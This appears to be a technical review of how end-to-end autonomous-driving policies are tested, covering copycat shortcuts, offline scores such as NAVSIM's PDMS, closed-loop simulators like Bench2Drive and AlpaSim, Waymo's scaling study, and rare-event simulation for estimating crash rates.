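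Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, argue that ordinary recordings are too easy a test because the car's future depends so heavily on its past. Their benchmark keeps one second of recorded motion from the Waymo Open Dataset and changes the destination. It searches the map for other places, as far away as the original goal, that the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight. A policy that only extrapolates its past motion cannot reach them all. Zhou and colleagues report that a transformer trained by imitation became safer and more adaptable when combined with reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of driving.

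However, hiding the past does not always help. In *CarPlanner* (2025), randomly hiding the car's past positions and current speed improved closed-loop driving for a planner trained by imitation. The same technique made a planner trained by reinforcement learning worse, because it interfered with estimating how good each action was.

Other planners benefit from a memory of their earlier plans. *LHPF* (2024) compares planners with and without access to their earlier plans during an overtaking manoeuvre, and reports that the one with access kept to its original plan. This planner scored 81.25 with reactive traffic, the highest among the purely learned methods in the comparison. The planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) also uses its earlier predictions and plans. In CARLA it successfully completed 22.7 percent of its test routes, compared with 16.4 percent for UniAD and 15.0 percent for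 VAD. The three planners differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Not All History Helps*, that a plan made while cruising is a poor guide once the car has to brake, stop or restart. In one of their examples, an earlier planner stays close to the recorded path for three seconds, but its outdated plan then leads it into the space another vehicle will occupy at six seconds. Their planner learns how much weight to give its previous plan. Versions that used one past planning cycle had lower displacement errors and collision rates than versions that used two or four. Those comparisons used recordings from the nuScenes dataset, so they do not establish how the planner would behave after making mistakes of its own.

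Research on robot arms is similarly mixed. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that several ways of training with long histories worked readily in all tasks but one, where performance fell substantially as the history grew. The researchers suspect causal confusion, made worse by sparse images in which different situations looked alike. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that training policies to also predict their past actions did not reliably make long histories useful. Reusing a fixed image encoder from a policy with a short history helped more, though not in every task.

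The copying shortcut remains a risk in 2026, but memory does not always cause it. Models that combine vision and language have not solved this problem either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving and notes that planners can score competitively using only the car's own motion and a navigation command.

### Checks for sequence models

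The most direct check is to change the past images while keeping the current one. Chuang and colleagues took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced all the past images with copies of the current one. The ordinary policy with history chose to stop in 41 percent of these cases, and their improved policy in 16 percent. Repeating the current image also makes other vehicles appear stationary, so a few of these stops may be reasonable. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing policies than as absolute error rates.

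A tester can also shuffle the past frames or replace them with frames from another recording. These histories may be physically impossible, and a policy may respond badly because its training data contained nothing like them. Training a second policy without the car's own history, as Cheng and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires another training run. If the second policy has a higher prediction loss but drives better, copying by the first policy is a likely explanation.

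Removing the scene is also a useful test. When *Bridging Past and Future* gave its planner blank images, the planner's average displacement error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 m and its collision rate from 0.09 to 1.83 percent, so it was clearly using its cameras. A policy whose predictions barely changed in this test would be relying largely on memory.

The predictability test of Wen and colleagues needs only a record of actions. The tester uses a small network to predict each action from the previous ones, then compares its error on the expert's actions with its error on the policy's. Both records should cover the same routes and traffic, because anyone's actions are easy to predict on an empty road. A smooth driving style also lowers the error, so a much lower error on the policy's actions is a reason to investigate further but does not by itself prove copying.

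Tests of starting from rest have to run in closed loop. On a recording, a copying policy misses the frame where the driver presses the throttle, but one frame later its input starts to show the new action and the policy switches too, so it appears to be only slightly delayed. A simulator can place the stopped car at a green light with a clear road ahead and measure how long it takes to move off. The eight-second limit that Codevilla and colleagues used would be a simple failure criterion.

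Testing how a policy reacts to sudden changes requires pairs of runs with the same scene but different histories. For example, the car can approach a stop sign at a steady speed in one run and already be braking at the same point in the other. A policy with the fault that Bansal and colleagues describe would stop only in the run where braking had begun. A tester can also have a pedestrian step out while the car is cruising, accelerating or slowing, and compare the reaction times. At 15 m/s, an extra half-second of delay adds 7.5 m to the stopping distance.

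Recurrent networks need a further check, because their internal state can carry over through a whole drive. Suppose one value in that state follows the rule

hₜ = 0.999 · hₜ₋₁ + b

where b is a small constant input and h starts at zero. After a ten-second training clip of 100 steps, h has reached about 95b. After ten minutes of driving it is close to 1,000b, more than ten times the highest value in training, and the rest of the network has never had to handle such a value. A transformer with a fixed window discards old frames and avoids this particular build-up, unless it also passes its own plans or features forward.

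Short tests cannot expose such a fault. Cheng and colleagues ran nuPlan simulations that each lasted 15 seconds. A longer test could pause the simulator every few minutes and continue from the same point twice, once with the accumulated state and once with a state rebuilt from the last ten seconds. Some differences would be legitimate, since a driver should remember a speed-limit sign from a minute ago. But if the car brakes late for a pedestrian with the accumulated state and not with the rebuilt one, the accumulated state caused the delay.

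## The view that better offline scores can stand in for driving

A policy that predicts well but drives badly casts doubt on prediction loss, but not necessarily on offline testing. Some researchers conclude that offline testing needs a better score. They still use recorded data, but they test whether the policy's own path would hit anything, leave the road or make progress, rather than how far it is from a recorded path.

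There are strong practical reasons to use offline scores in place of driving tests. Logs contain real sensor data, while simulators mostly draw their images with computer graphics. These differ visibly from camera images, and a policy may fail in simulation because of that difference alone. Offline tests are also repeatable. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used offline score, reports that a deterministic policy gets the same result every time, which is not true in the simulator CARLA. Offline tests also need less computation. At ten decisions a second, a closed-loop simulator must generate new sensor data and run the policy 80 times for eight seconds of driving, while NAVSIM runs the policy once per scene. NAVSIM's first competition, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams.

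### NAVSIM's rule-based score

In each scene, the policy receives recorded camera images and laser measurements, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It plans a path for the next four seconds and gets no further input. A controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, named after a rule-based planner that uses it to choose between paths:

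PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions do not count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it stays inside.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit another vehicle within a set time by keeping its speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
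- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.
- EP (ego progress, "ego" being the field's word for the car under test) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover. It cannot exceed 1.

A car that drives cleanly but covers only 80 percent of the reference distance scores 1 × 1 × (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.917. If it hits a pedestrian, NC is 0 and so is the score, however smooth the drive was.

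PDMS fixes the problem in the earlier example of an obstacle in a wide lane, where squared error favoured driving straight into it. Passing on the left and passing on the right can score equally well, and hitting the obstacle at least halves the score. The weights are still a matter of judgement. A car that stands still on a clear road scores 7/12 (0.583), the same as one that makes full progress but comes dangerously close to another vehicle.

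NAVSIM scores each scene and then averages the scores. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against averaging the terms first and then putting those averages into the formula. For TransFuser, a policy that uses cameras and a laser scanner, that shortcut gives 80.1 out of 100 instead of the correct 84.0, probably because the policy's failures cluster in the same scenes and the shortcut penalises them more than once.

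The developers also removed easy scenes. On unfiltered recordings, holding speed and heading scored 79, against 91 for the human drivers. They dropped every scene in which this rule scored above 80. They also dropped scenes in which the human scored below 80, because many of those had faulty labels. On the 12,000 remaining test scenes, holding speed and heading scored 20.6, a policy given only its own motion and the navigation instruction scored 65.6, and the humans scored 94.8. A policy that ignores the road therefore does much worse here than on benchmarks that use displacement error. But the filter also raised the human score by removing the scenes in which humans did badly.

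Policies have nearly closed the remaining gap to the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports scores of 94.0 and 94.6 for a camera-only policy trained partly on synthetic data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists another policy at 94.9, slightly above the human score.

These policies are not as safe as human drivers. The camera policy averaged about 99 percent on the collision term, so it had an at-fault collision in roughly one scene in a hundred, or about once every seven minutes of scored driving. The rate on a road would be lower, because the scenes are unusually difficult and the recorded traffic cannot brake to avoid a crash. But a policy can score within a point of a human and still have an unacceptable collision rate.

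Small differences between top scores also mean little. The scores of three TransFuser training runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by about half a point, more than the gap between 94.6 and 94.9. Yang and colleagues add that many developers now use PDMS as a reward in training. A policy can then raise its score by exploiting an easy component, and the score is no longer an independent check.

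### Testing positions beside the recorded path

NAVSIM v2 extends the formula. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the weights:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16

DDC, driving-direction compliance, penalises driving on the wrong side. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), its value is 1 for less than 2 m of wrong-way travel, 0.5 for 2 to 6 m, and 0 beyond that. TLC covers traffic lights, and LK covers lane keeping. Two terms replace the old comfort term: history comfort (HC), which considers the car's recent motion, and extended comfort (EC), which compares plans made at successive moments. The score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. This avoids penalising a policy for map errors, but it can also excuse bad driving that the human shared.

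The larger change is a method called pseudo-simulation, which tests the policy from positions the recorded car never occupied. Before the test, the developers use 3D Gaussian splatting to build a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. From this model, they render what the cameras would have seen from other positions and headings. The policy first plans a four-second path from the real images. It then plans again from each of about twelve rendered views, and the views closest to the end of its first path count most. The final score is the product of the results from the two stages.

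For example, a policy might score 0.9 in the first stage and finish near two rendered positions, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. If it drives perfectly from the first position (scoring 1) but leaves the road from the second (scoring 0), its second-stage score is 0.8 and its total is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The test runs the policy 13 times instead of 80, and it needs no live simulator because the developers render the images in advance.

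Starting a test from a rendered off-centre position can reveal faults that a test from recorded positions would miss. The backwards steering policy described earlier, which steers away from the lane centre, multiplies its offset by about 2.9 in four seconds. If it starts 1 cm off centre, it drifts to about 3 cm, which would not trigger any rule. If it starts from a rendered position half a metre off, it drifts to more than 1.4 m and crosses the lane line.

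To check whether policies might fail because the rendered images look wrong, the developers tested a camera policy trained only on real images. Its extended score fell from 62.3 to 61.0 on rendered views from the original positions and to 44.2 on views from displaced positions, so most of the loss came from the displacement.

The harder test also separates policies with nearly the same score on the original benchmark. In the results Yang and colleagues collected, EponaV2 and SpanVLA scored 90.4 and 90.3 on the original benchmark, but 52.0 and 40.1 on navhard, the difficult set of scenes for pseudo-simulation.

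Pseudo-simulation, however, covers only two four-second stretches, so it cannot expose a fault that builds up over minutes in a recurrent network's state. In the second stage, the other vehicles follow simple rules and stay centred in their lanes, which leaves out much of the negotiation that makes merging difficult.

### Scoring by human preference

Some qualities of good driving are hard to write as rules, such as whether a driver yields at the right moment. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) uses human judgement to assess these. The dataset contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours, of situations that occur less than 0.03 percent of the time in daily driving. Raters scored several possible paths for the same situation, and a policy's Rater Feedback Score depends on how highly they rated the paths that its own path resembles. A policy can therefore score well without repeating what the recorded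 driver did.

Yang and colleagues list four policies with ratings between 7.56 and 7.99 out of 10. The order of the policies by rating differs from their order by displacement error. Fast-dDrive was rated higher than NoRD (7.82 against 7.71), although its path was on average slightly further from the recorded one over five seconds (2.91 m against 2.89 m).

The method depends on whether raters can tell from a path how the situation would have developed. They can see that a path cuts off a cyclist, but they have to guess whether an oncoming driver would have slowed down. The score also covers only one plan, so it does not measure whether the policy could recover from a mistake.

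### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that offline scores can guide development. The researchers, at Waymo, investigated whether a model that predicts better because it was trained with more computation also drives better. They used only plain log loss, without any safety rules.

The 84 transformers trained for the study have between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. In each one, an encoder processes the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of road users' past motion. A decoder then predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, selecting each step from a fixed vocabulary of small movements, much as a language model selects words. The models do not process camera images, so the study cannot show whether scaling helps a policy that has to recognise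 objects itself.

The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 45 times the size of the largest public urban dataset of 2018. But they cover only 5.6 million miles, a distance over which average US drivers would have about ten police-reported crashes.

The researchers used seven training budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and looked for the best model size at each. With ten times the computation, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Log loss and displacement error both fell steadily as the budget grew.

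To test driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained the models further to plan for the autonomous car alone along a given route. Each simulated scenario lasted 30 seconds. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded motion, while learned models controlled others and could react. Ten times a second, the policy sampled 128 possible paths and chose the one with the lowest value of

average distance to the other sampled paths − α · (its progress − average progress)

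The car followed that path for a tenth of a second, and then the policy planned again. The first term favours a typical path and the second favours one that gets further. Some models drive more assertively than others, so the researchers adjusted α for each model, aiming for a similar ratio of scenarios in which the car got much further than the human driver to scenarios in which it fell well behind.

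A scenario counted as a failure if the car progressed significantly more than the human driver, progressed significantly less, or caused a collision. The number of failures fell with the training computation C roughly as

failures = a · C⁻ᵇ + K

where a, b and K are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in computation removes the same proportion of the failures above K, but K itself remains. Baniodeh and colleagues concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

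Their explanation for why earlier studies had more negative findings is reasonable. Those studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, any of which could affect driving without affecting the offline score. Here only the scale changed. The result also fits Foster and colleagues' theory that log loss can keep errors from compounding when a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions.

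### How far the Waymo result reaches

Every model in the study had the same architecture, so the results cannot show that a lower loss identifies the better driver when two designs differ. Wang and colleagues also interpret the relationship as holding within one family of models but not across architectures. The result could still be useful to a company that keeps enlarging one design, but someone comparing competing designs could not rely on it.

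The researchers needed closed-loop simulation to calibrate α, and they appear to have used the same scenarios to choose it and to count the failures. The curve therefore shows how the policies drive after simulation has corrected their assertiveness. A developer with only offline scores would not know what correction to make, and an uncorrected policy might drive too timidly or too aggressively despite its low loss.

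The definition of failure weakens the safety claim further. Two of its three conditions measure how closely the car matches the human driver's progress, which is similar to what the models learned to predict. A policy that waits much longer than the human for a pedestrian fails, even if waiting was the safer choice. The published curve combines all three conditions, so total failures could fall while collisions stayed the same or rose. If failures dropped from 100 to 60 while collisions rose from 5 to 8, the curve would show only the drop in total failures.

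Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving metrics. Their budgets span just over two orders of magnitude, compared with seven in the language-model research that inspired the study. For the displacement errors, a parabola fit better than a power law. Predicting the failure rate of a policy trained with a thousand times more computation would therefore be speculative.

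Even within the measured range, the trend describes models with very different training budgets. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of the same size with almost the same loss. Block and colleagues found that such versions can still behave very differently, and a scaling curve cannot show which one drives better.

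## The view that a policy must be judged by driving in simulation

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy with almost the same loss can run both in a simulator and compare the results. Many researchers consider this the minimum evidence for any claim about driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that a low displacement error often does not show whether a policy avoids collisions, obeys traffic rules, reaches its destination comfortably or recovers from errors. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call driving inherently closed-loop because the vehicle must react to the consequences of its own actions.

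Merging shows why a policy must be judged by driving in simulation. When a car edges toward a gap, the driver behind may respond by braking or closing the gap, and the policy's next decision depends on which. A recording contains only one response, and it was to a different car's approach. Pseudo-simulation, which covers two four-second plans, may end just as the merge becomes difficult.

Simulators differ in the information they give the policy and in how other road users behave.

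| Simulator | What the policy receives | Other road users | What testers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, Waymax | Map and positions of road users | Repeat their recorded motion or follow a driving rule | Collisions, leaving the road, progress |
| CARLA, including Bench2Drive | Computer-drawn camera images, laser and radar data | Programmed vehicles and pedestrians | Driving score, success rate |
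| HUGSIM, AlpaSim | Camera images rendered from rebuilt real scenes | Repeat their recorded motion in AlpaSim's 2026 challenge | Collisions, leaving the road, progress |
| Learned video world models | Camera images generated by a neural network | Move as the network predicts | Events inferred from the generated images |

### Replayed traffic and early recurrent driver models

In log replay, only the tested car departs from the recording. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) used this method to test models of human highway driving. The data were public recordings of two US highways, 45 minutes from each. The models received the car's speed, its lane position and the distances along 20 simulated laser beams, and chose an acceleration and a turn rate ten times a second.

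The researchers trained both ordinary and recurrent networks with behaviour cloning and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to tell the model's actions from a human's, and the model earns a reward whenever the second network classifies its actions as human. A model trained with GAIL drives in the simulator throughout training, so it also gets feedback on situations its own mistakes create.

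Each model then drove 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times each. One such simulated drive is called a rollout. For m scenes with n rollouts each, the researchers computed the error after a given number of seconds as

error = √[ (1/(m·n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ − v̂ᵢⱼ)² ]

where vᵢ is the human driver's position, speed or lane offset in scene i, and v̂ᵢⱼ is the model's value in rollout j. They also measured how often the model collided, changed lane or braked harder than 3 m/s², and how long it spent more than a metre off the road.

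Behaviour cloning was the more accurate method for about two seconds, after which its errors grew. Of the learned models, only those trained with GAIL stayed on the road for extended stretches. A recurrent layer improved the GAIL models but mostly did not help the cloned ones. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) concluded that recurrence alone does not solve compounding error. Kuefler and colleagues had also left the previous action out of the models' inputs because they found that the models relied on it too heavily.

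The rollouts showed why a tester needs several measures. One baseline drew its actions from the same distribution whatever the road looked like. It only drove straight ahead, so it never braked hard but often collided. The recurrent GAIL model had realistic collision and lane-change rates, but on straight roads it kept switching between slight left and right turns.

Log replay also inflates collision counts, because the other vehicles do not respond properly when the tested car departs from the recording. Kuefler and colleagues gave these vehicles emergency braking to keep them from rear-ending the tested car. Even so, a rule-based controller that should never have collided had about the same collision rate as the recurrent GAIL model.

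### Traffic that reacts

nuPlan and Waymax, which Waymo released in 2023, both start from recordings of real traffic. They can replay that traffic or let a rule control it. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and the gap d to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d\*/d)²]

d\* = d₀ + τv + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v₀ is the desired speed, d₀ the minimum gap, τ the minimum time gap, a the maximum acceleration and b the preferred braking rate. Δv is how much faster the vehicle is travelling than the one ahead.

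Suppose the tested car pulls in 15 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at its desired speed of 15 m/s. The tested car is moving at 10 m/s and holds that speed. With the settings Kuefler and colleagues used for emergency braking (d₀ = 1 m, τ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 2.5 m/s²), the desired gap d\* is about 22 m and the follower brakes at 6.6 m/s². A replayed follower would keep its speed and hit the car three seconds later.

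The rule considers only the vehicle ahead, so a simulated driver that uses it never slows down to let someone in and never refuses to give way once a car has entered its lane. A policy that forces its way into every gap could therefore score well.

Learned driver models could make simulated traffic more realistic, but they have to remain stable when many of them share a road. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that a model trained as the only controlled car deteriorated rapidly as it controlled more of the vehicles, because one vehicle's small errors can disturb its neighbours. Training many copies together greatly slowed this decline. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) tested such models in 10,000 rollouts in which they controlled 100 vehicles. Adding penalties for collisions, hard braking and leaving the road reduced all three and brought the simulated paths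 closer to the recorded ones. The method assumes that all drivers have the same goals and do not cooperate, which is only roughly true of real traffic.

The type of simulated traffic can also favour a particular policy design. *CCIL* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2023) removes the car's own past motion from the inputs of a transformer policy, partly to prevent the car from failing to restart after a stop. Its stability argument assumes that other drivers quickly recover from any disturbance the car causes. Log replay always satisfies this assumption because the car cannot disturb recorded traffic, so a policy that depends on it should also be tested in traffic that reacts.

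### Bench2Drive and its driving score

CARLA's world is hand-built, so a tester can stage situations that rarely appear in recordings. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of CARLA tests, has 44 kinds of scenario. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) reports five routes per scenario, or 220 in total. According to *iPad* (2025), each route is about 150 m long and has one safety-critical situation. The policy can use six cameras, a laser scanner, five radars and a detailed map (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The official training set has two million frames from a learned expert driving in CARLA.

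For a set of N routes, the driving score is

driving score = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ · Πₖ pₖ^(nᵢₖ)

where Rᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes, pₖ is the penalty factor for one type of infraction, and nᵢₖ is the number of times the car commits it. The factor is 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but does each of these once scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives faultlessly for 42 percent of the route and then stops for good also scores 42.

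The success rate is stricter. *BLUE* (2026) defines it as the share of routes that the car completes in the allotted time without any traffic violation, so neither of the two cars above would succeed.

Suppose one policy finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each, while another drives perfectly on 60 percent of the routes and never moves on the rest. Both have a driving score of 60, but their success rates are 0 and 60 percent. The first policy collides every 150 m, while the second never does. The success rate distinguishes these two policies, but it would not distinguish the second from one that also drove perfectly on 60 percent of the routes but crashed on the rest.

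A safety claim needs a collision rate per mile, and Bench2Drive's routes contain far more hazards than ordinary roads do. Converting its results would require knowing how often each situation occurs in the intended operational design domain:

collisions per mile = Σₛ fₛ · qₛ

where fₛ is the number of times per mile that a car meets situation s, and qₛ is the probability that the policy then collides. If a vehicle cuts in front of the car once every 50 miles and the policy hits it one time in 100, this situation alone causes a collision every 5,000 miles, about 100 times the rate at which US drivers have police-reported crashes.

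Bench2Drive also divides its scenarios into five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. A success rate for each skill helps developers find a policy's weak points. Its comfort score is much less useful because, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck*, it mostly measures how long the car stands still.

The routes are short to make it easier to see which situation caused a failure. *AdaWM* (2025) contrasts them with the 7 to 10 km routes of CARLA's own leaderboard, which are difficult to complete without errors. If a policy handled 99 percent of 150 m stretches correctly and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 63 percent of 7 km routes without an error. But short routes cannot expose faults that build up slowly, so BLUE's tests include a second benchmark, Longest6 v2, with longer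 routes. The third benchmark in BLUE's tests, Fail2Drive, has 100 standard routes and 100 that contain rare, difficult situations.

### Testing openpilot in rebuilt scenes

Like NAVSIM's pseudo-simulation, HUGSIM and AlpaSim use neural reconstruction to rebuild recorded scenes in three dimensions. They render new camera images as the car moves, whereas pseudo-simulation renders a few views in advance.

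*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such scenes to test and retrain openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose vision network learned from a large amount of real driving. Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead, but it has no route input and cannot turn at intersections. A transformer combines eight pairs of frames taken 0.2 seconds apart.

Their main test used 433 AlpaSim scenes with replayed traffic. A rollout scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 m from its route. Otherwise, the score was

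min(p/0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress divided by the recorded driver's. A car that safely covers 60 percent of the recorded distance scores 0.75, and one that never moves scores 0.

The researchers first trained openpilot further on human driving logs, adding inputs for the route and the car's own motion. They then applied DAgger in the simulator. A program with access to the map acted as the expert and supplied a path back to the route from many of the positions the policy reached. When they tested each version, a separate rule-based layer normally controlled the speed, based partly on openpilot's estimate of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead.

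| Version of openpilot | Average score | Scenes scoring zero | Left road or route | At-fault front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After more training on logs | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After training in the simulator | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| The same, without the limit based on the vehicle ahead | about 0.76 | 103 | 19 | 76 |

The first row does not measure openpilot's reliability on the road, because many of the scenes required it to do things it was never designed to do. The more informative comparison is between the second and third rows, where training on the policy's own mistakes greatly reduced how often the car left the road or its route but did not reduce front collisions. The program's corrections covered only the path and never included braking.

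The last row shows why it is important to test the complete system. Removing one speed rule, without changing the neural network, increased front collisions fivefold. The car spun in 32 scenes when the network's planned path went directly to AlpaSim's controller.

A longer initial period of training on human logs gave the best displacement error of the versions compared, but it also added the most at-fault failures, 18. The change in the average score was within the noise.

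The rollouts also helped explain the remaining collisions. Over three training runs, the final policy caused 44 front collisions. The researchers knew the human driver's timing for 35 of them, and in 31 of those the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. They suspect that rules meant to stop the car from driving too slowly contributed to this.

A tester should consider collisions together with distance, as results from HUGSIM show. The released version of openpilot had the best collision score of the seven systems that Gao and colleagues compared there, but it completed only 22 percent of its routes on average because it often stalled. The retrained version completed 54 percent, and its overall score rose from 0.182 to 0.460, level with the other two leading systems. The retrained version had not been trained in HUGSIM, so the improvement was not specific to AlpaSim.

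These tests still leave out important parts of driving. The AlpaSim score does not penalize running a red light, and a car that stops correctly at the light but moves off late may be hit from behind by a replayed vehicle. The researchers also used the 433 scenes to choose their training method, so the result of 0.907 is probably somewhat optimistic. An earlier version came third on the private scenes of NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which is a more independent result.

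### Worlds generated by a neural network

A learned video world model does not need a three-dimensional reconstruction. It predicts the next camera image from the previous images and the car's actions:

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

The policy responds to the generated image, its action is used to make the next prediction, and the process repeats. In principle, every road user can react to the car, including in ways no one programmed.

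But the reactions are only as accurate as the model's predictions. Logs contain very few collisions, so a model might wrongly show another vehicle moving out of the way when the policy drives toward it. The model's errors can also compound as it generates new images from earlier ones. And because it produces pixels instead of exact positions, a separate program has to detect collisions.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, note that generated video can look plausible even though only a small part of it represents the shapes, motion and interactions that matter for planning. Their system, AgentWorld, uses a more compact world model inside the policy to help it plan rather than to test it. Guan and colleagues list validating world models among the field's open problems. At present, a low collision rate in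 a generated world is weak evidence that a policy is safe, although a collision there is a good reason to investigate the policy.

### How far current results are from human reliability

On Bench2Drive, AgentWorld has a driving score of 81.17 and a success rate of 61.36 percent, the highest of the eight policies in its comparison. The comparison omits TFv6, a recent policy that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe as strong, so AgentWorld may not be the best overall. The policy in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores 77.90 and succeeds on 55 percent of routes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced the part of UniAD's network that plans the path and speed, which raised its driving score by 28.5 points to 74.29. The modified policy has a success rate of 49.09 percent.

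The reported decimals overstate how precisely such policies can be compared. AgentWorld succeeded on 135 of the 220 routes, and AutoVLA, the next policy in its comparison, on 127. If the routes are treated as a random sample, AgentWorld's success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Repeating the same route can also change the result. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a learned expert three times through one scenario that required hard braking, and its speed at a given point on the route had an average standard deviation of about 3 m/s between runs. More rollouts per route would measure this variation, but testing how the policy handles new situations requires new routes.

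All these policies are far less reliable than human drivers. AgentWorld failed on 85 of the 220 routes, which together cover about 33 km (20 miles). Some of those failures may have been timeouts or minor violations. Suppose only one in ten of the failures was a crash, and a car on ordinary roads met a situation this difficult only once every 100 miles. The policy would still crash about every 2,600 miles, roughly 200 times as often as US drivers have a police-reported crash.

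If a policy succeeded on all 220 routes, its true failure rate on similar routes could still be as high as 1.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A simulator can generate more driving, but a policy as reliable as a human driver would have to drive continuously at 30 mph for about two years, on average, to have one police-reportable crash, and almost all of that driving would be uneventful.

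## The view that rare failures must be searched for and weighted

Crashes are rare in ordinary simulated traffic, so some researchers use rare-event estimation, which makes dangerous situations much more common and then corrects for the change. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe the goal as estimating the probability of an accident when traffic behaves as it normally does in the real world. If the method works, a developer can estimate a car's crash rate before it goes on a public road.

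### Why ordinary simulation needs so many runs

Suppose a tester simulates N runs in normal traffic, and the policy fails in each with probability p. The obvious estimate of p is the number of failures divided by N. Its standard error, as a fraction of p, is

relative standard error = √[(1 − p)/(N·p)] ≈ 1/√(N·p)

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees, which is N·p on average. A relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p runs. If p is one in a million, that is 10⁸ runs, or about 32 years of driving at ten seconds per run. The developer would have to repeat these runs after every retraining.

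A failure rate of one in a million runs is not a demanding target. A ten-second run at 30 mph covers a twelfth of a mile, so a policy with that rate would fail about every 83,000 miles. That is more than six times as often as US drivers have a police-reported crash.

### Finding failures without measuring their frequency

The simplest way to get more failures is to search for them. In adversarial scenario generation, a program controls the other road users and looks for behaviour that makes the policy crash. Finding any such scenario is called falsification. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, object that falsification often returns exotic scenarios and does not show which ones matter. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), falsification also usually covers only a limited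 part of the failure space.

Adaptive stress testing is a more selective search. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure. In one example from *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a car approaches a crosswalk while the search controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. A reinforcement-learning program chooses these disturbances step by step. A typical reward has two parts:

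- at each step, log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the chosen disturbance a in normal conditions
- at the end, 0 for a collision, or a large penalty that grows with the closest distance the car kept from the other road user

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so among all collisions the likeliest earns the most.

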